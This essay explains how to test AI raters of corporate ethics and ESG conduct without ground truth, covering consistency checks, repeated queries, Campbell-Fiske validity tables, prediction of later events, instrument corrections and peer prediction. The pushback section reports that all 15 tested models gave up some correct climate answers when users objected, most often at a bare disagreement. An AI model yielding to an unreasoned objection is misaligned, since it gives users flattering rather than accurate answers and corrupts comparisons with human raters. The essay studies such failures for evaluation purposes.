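A tester can find out whether the facts matter to a verdict by changing them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out a general method for testing models when nobody knows the correct answers. The tester looks for inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage of the football World Cup can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. If a model's answers break the relation, at least one is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

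Researchers tested the consistency of bail decisions made by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, using data on 1,560 criminal suspects. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. People who disagree about how strict bail should be can still agree that an extra crime is no reason to release someone. Likewise, analysts who disagree about lobbying can agree that a mine should not get a better grade because more of its workers were killed.

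Similar tests for a company's grade could look like this:

| Change to the company's file | What should happen to the grade |
|---|---|
| Replace the company's name with "Company A" | No change |
| Put the paragraphs in a different order | No change |
| Translate the file into another language | No change |
| Double the number of deaths at the mine | It falls, or at least doesn't rise |
| Add that an appeal court overturned a fine | It rises, or at least doesn't fall |

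Translation is a demanding test. In the UNESCO tests, models averaged 88.6% in English but 78.3% in Swahili, so a company's grade might depend on the language the analyst uses.

Deciding which details are irrelevant takes some judgment. A rater who recognises a company's name may know its size and past offences, which some analysts consider relevant. The tester should put those facts in the file before removing the name, so that only the name changes.

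A rater can fail a test and still be good overall. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In a few positions, rotating or mirroring the board in ways that made no difference to the game changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. But an investor who relies on a single verdict about a mine has more reason to worry about rare blunders than someone who only needs good results on average.

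Passing some tests doesn't guarantee passing others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, the share of question pairs with strongly contradictory answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of questions that got clearly different answers when reworded rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains an AI to pass certain tests should therefore reserve others that weren't used in training.

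Changing the details that the model weights most heavily also helps. A classifier for human rights cases rarely changed its verdict when Fluri and colleagues reworded a random fact. When they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

A rater can be coherent and still wrong. Suppose an AI starts every company at 100 points, then takes off one point for each worker killed and one for each form filed late. It ignores names, wording and order, and more deaths always mean a lower grade. It would pass every test of this kind, although it treats a death as no worse than late paperwork. To catch this error, a tester has to judge how much each fact should matter, which is a value judgment even if nobody on the panel would dispute it. Coherence tests also can't show whether analysts who ignore lobbying or analysts who count it are right, because both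 groups may apply their standards perfectly.

### Repeated questions and pushback

The tester can also repeat the same question unchanged. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models score chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The steadiest models gave their own most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and others did so only 40% to 50% of the time. A model that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would do so about 38% of the time. The models were scoring general quality, not ethics, and the researchers used a setting that makes models' outputs vary.

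They also tried a remedy, which was to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of letting the model pick a score. If a model gives 60% to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4, its rating is 3.4 every time. This removes only occasion noise.

Ratings may also change because a user objects. In the UNESCO tests, researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions that the models had answered correctly. They began by simply disagreeing, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. According to Global Issues, every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement. Changing an answer because of made-up evidence is more excusable than changing it because of a bare "I disagree", since a model that can't check the evidence has some reason to take it seriously.

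Climate science has correct answers, so the researchers knew that the models were wrong to give way. With ethical ratings, the tester often won't know whether giving way was wrong, but a user's objection without reasons is still poor evidence about a mine, especially when experts are known to disagree. Giving way can also make a comparison with human raters unreliable. In the lobbying example, an AI could seem to agree with all ten analysts if each told it their view first.

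An AI that never changes its mind would resist pushback, but it would also ignore a court ruling that cleared the company. A better test of validity therefore checks that the grade stays the same after a bare objection and changes after a relevant new fact.

### Campbell and Fiske's table

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske developed a test of whether scores for different traits measure different things. They argued that two methods of measuring the same trait should give similar results (convergent validity) and that measures of different traits should be less similar (discriminant validity). Checking both requires at least two traits and two methods. For company ratings, the traits are categories and the methods are raters.

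Suppose that an analyst and two AIs each score several hundred mines on emissions and labour. Each AI's correlations with the analyst might be:

| Pair of scores | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's emissions score and AI's emissions score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Analyst's labour score and AI's labour score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Analyst's emissions score and AI's labour score | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Analyst's labour score and AI's emissions score | 0.15 | 0.45 |
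| AI's emissions score and AI's labour score | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Analyst's emissions score and analyst's labour score | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second AI's labour scores are nearly as close to the analyst's emissions scores as to the analyst's labour scores. Its labour and emissions scores correlate with each other at 0.80, much more than either correlates with the analyst's score in the same category. Campbell and Fiske would count this as a failure of discriminant validity. The AI seems to repeat one general judgment of each mine in both categories, which is the rater effect. A tester who compared only scores in the same category would miss this and think that the two AIs were equally good.

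The correlation of 0.80 wouldn't prove this by itself, because clean mines might also treat their workers well. The analyst's correlation of 0.20 makes that less likely, though the analyst could have missed a real connection.

Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as different as possible. If the analyst and the AI both rely on the mine's own report, and the report understates emissions, they will make the same mistake. Their emissions scores will then agree and can still be distinct from their labour scores, so the table will appear to show strong validity despite the error. Two language models with similar training are an even weaker pair of methods.

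The table is also less useful in categories such as taxes, where human raters barely agree. An AI with a low correlation there has failed to match a consensus that the raters don't have.

### Predicting later events

Another way to test ratings is to compare them with later events. ESG ratings have no equivalent of default, the event used to check credit ratings, but they might predict strikes, spills or prosecutions. Serafeim and Yoon (2022), in *Stock price reactions to ESG news*, tested whether ESG ratings predict how good or bad later news about a company will be.

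Kellogg Insight's *How Useful Are ESG Ratings for Sustainable Investors?* (2021) describes an earlier version of the study. Serafeim and Yoon averaged the ratings of MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters and compared the averages with 31,854 observations of ESG news from 2010 to 2018. A data firm's software had scored the news from negative to positive. Companies with higher average ratings tended to get better news later. The averages predicted news less well for companies on which the agencies disagreed a lot, perhaps because an average of conflicting ratings is less informative about any one company.

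MSCI's ratings predicted the news best. MSCI also differs most from the other agencies in what it covers, so a rater can differ from the rest and still have useful information. An AI that disagrees with most agencies might also do well on this test.

This is better evidence than agreement alone, because the later news doesn't depend on whether the raters agree. Serafeim and Yoon call it "just one dimension of the quality of ESG ratings", though one they think investors expect. It still falls far short of testing ethical judgment, because whether something becomes a scandal depends on who is watching. A famous clothing brand may get bad press for one unsafe factory, while a mine in a remote valley can poison a river for years without a reporter noticing. Some conduct, such as legal lobbying against a water law, may be wrong without causing a scandal. Newspapers can also accuse a company falsely.

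A rater with no ethical judgment could pass a test of how well its ratings predict bad headlines about companies. Companies with bad headlines one year will often have more the next, so counting last year's headlines might predict this year's quite well. A tester should check whether an AI's ratings predict events better than this count does. The events must also have happened after the AI's training data ends, because otherwise the AI may reproduce them from that data instead of predicting them.

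### Correcting one noisy rating with another

Random errors in ratings make real relationships look weaker than they are, an effect statisticians call attenuation bias. Suppose that better conduct raises companies' share returns, and an agency's ratings measure conduct with a reliability of 0.54. A regression of returns on those ratings will show only 54% of the true effect, because some companies with high ratings were rated too high by chance.

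Berg, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, corrected for it by using other agencies' ratings as instruments. An instrument is a variable that helps isolate the part of a noisy measure that reflects the thing of interest. If agency A's ratings need correcting and agency B's serve as the instrument, then:

corrected effect = covariance of B's ratings with returns / covariance of B's ratings with A's ratings

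If the two agencies' errors are unrelated, A's errors drop out of the formula and B's affect neither covariance. With the same reliability for both agencies, the numerator is 0.54 times the true effect and the denominator is 0.54, so the result is the true effect. The correction multiplies the first estimate by 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9. In the agencies' actual data, the median increase was a factor of 2.1. (In their 2021 draft, Berg, Kölbel and colleagues put the downward bias at about 60%, which corresponds to a factor of 2.5.)

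So the correction works without anyone deciding which agency is right, but only if the agencies' errors are independent of each other. Suppose again that 0.14 of the 0.54 comes from a shared, undeserved preference for large companies, and that size has no effect on returns. The numerator is then only 0.40 times the true effect, and the corrected estimate recovers 74% of that effect. A shared mistake about the same few companies would bias the estimate in a similar way.

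Agency B's errors must also be unrelated to returns. This is doubtful if fund managers buy shares because B rates them highly, since B's mistakes would then push up prices directly. An AI's ratings could also serve as an instrument, but not if the AI was trained on articles that quote the agency whose ratings need correcting.

The method corrects an estimate for a whole group of companies. It can show that conduct, as measured by the agencies' common view, matters more for returns than a single rating suggests, but it can't show whether the mine deserves its grade. It also doesn't favor more accurate raters. Adding random errors to A's ratings would leave the corrected effect about the same, given enough companies, because the formula removes that kind of error.

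### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores individual raters. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) as a way to pay people for honest reviews that nobody can check. Their method uses one rater's answer to update a prediction of another rater's answer, and pays the first rater more if the updated prediction proves accurate.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh later described a version that is easier to calculate. For an AI and an analyst who each pass or fail many companies, it is:

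score = share of matches on the same company - share of matches on different companies

The second share comes from pairing the AI's verdict on one company with the analyst's verdict on another. With many companies, this share amounts to the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa, so the score equals kappa's numerator. The two analysts in the kappa example would score 0.80 - 0.58 = 0.22. As with kappa, an AI that passes every company scores 0, so an AI can't do well just by guessing the popular verdict.

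The score depends less on the majority view than a match rate does. In the lobbying example with 50 agreed passes, 20 agreed fails and 30 disputed companies, an AI that counts lobbying averages 0.32 against the ten analysts, while an AI that ignores it averages 0.27, even though six of the ten analysts also ignore it. The first AI passes 50% of the companies and the second passes 80%, and the score is higher for verdicts that divide companies more evenly, whatever standard they are based on.

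Errors that all the raters share are a more serious problem. Suppose half of the companies publish long sustainability reports, and all ten analysts are impressed by the length and pass those companies and fail the rest, although length has no connection with conduct. An AI that counts pages matches the analysts every time and scores 0.50, the highest possible score. An AI that judges conduct correctly matches them half the time, as it would by chance, and scores 0. The page counter scores higher because peer prediction measures whether an AI's verdicts carry information about the analysts' verdicts, which here depend only on report length. Comparing the AI with people who use different sources, such as a mine's neighbours or its safety inspectors, would make such an error easier to find.

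### Conclusions that survive a change of rater

When a tester cares less about each grade than about a conclusion drawn from many of them, they can replace the rater and see whether the conclusion holds. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) did this in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, a study of greenwashing (making a company look greener than it is). They used 2023 data on 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities.

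Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki measured each company's "talk" by its CDP climate score, which reflects its answers to a questionnaire, and its "walk" by its emissions per euro of revenue. Both scores are relative to other companies in the same sector, and a higher "walk" score means lower emissions. The gap is talk minus walk. For example, a company one standard deviation above average for talk and half a standard deviation below average for walk has a gap of 1.5. They then repeated the analysis on the same companies, replacing the CDP score with an environmental score from LSEG, the owner of Refinitiv.

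| Characteristic of the company | Effect on the gap with CDP's score | Effect with LSEG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a leading national share index | +0.78 | +0.02 |
| Uses more renewable energy | -0.31 | -0.26 |
| Spends more of its investment on green projects | -0.22 | -0.12 |

With CDP's score, membership of an index such as the FTSE 100 seems to be associated with much more talk than performance. Someone with only that data might have concluded that Europe's best-known companies are its worst greenwashers. With LSEG's score, the effect almost disappears, falling to 0.02. The paper calls this "a precisely estimated zero", but the margin of error is wide enough to allow an effect of nearly 0.4. Even so, the two results differ by more than chance would easily explain.

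The effect of renewable energy held under both talk scores, and Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki regard it as their most robust finding. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they changed only the talk score and kept the same emissions figures. Companies that use more renewable energy may have lower emissions, which would reduce the gap between talk and performance whichever agency scored their talk. The two versions of the gap correlate at 0.54, but the shared emissions figures would produce a correlation of 0.50 even if the two talk scores were unrelated to each other and to emissions. A stricter test would also change the measure of performance.

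A tester can add an AI's scores as a third set alongside those from CDP and LSEG. If a finding holds with all three, an investor can use it without first deciding which rates companies best. But if all three give large companies too much credit for what they publish, a finding that depends on this bias will also hold with all three.
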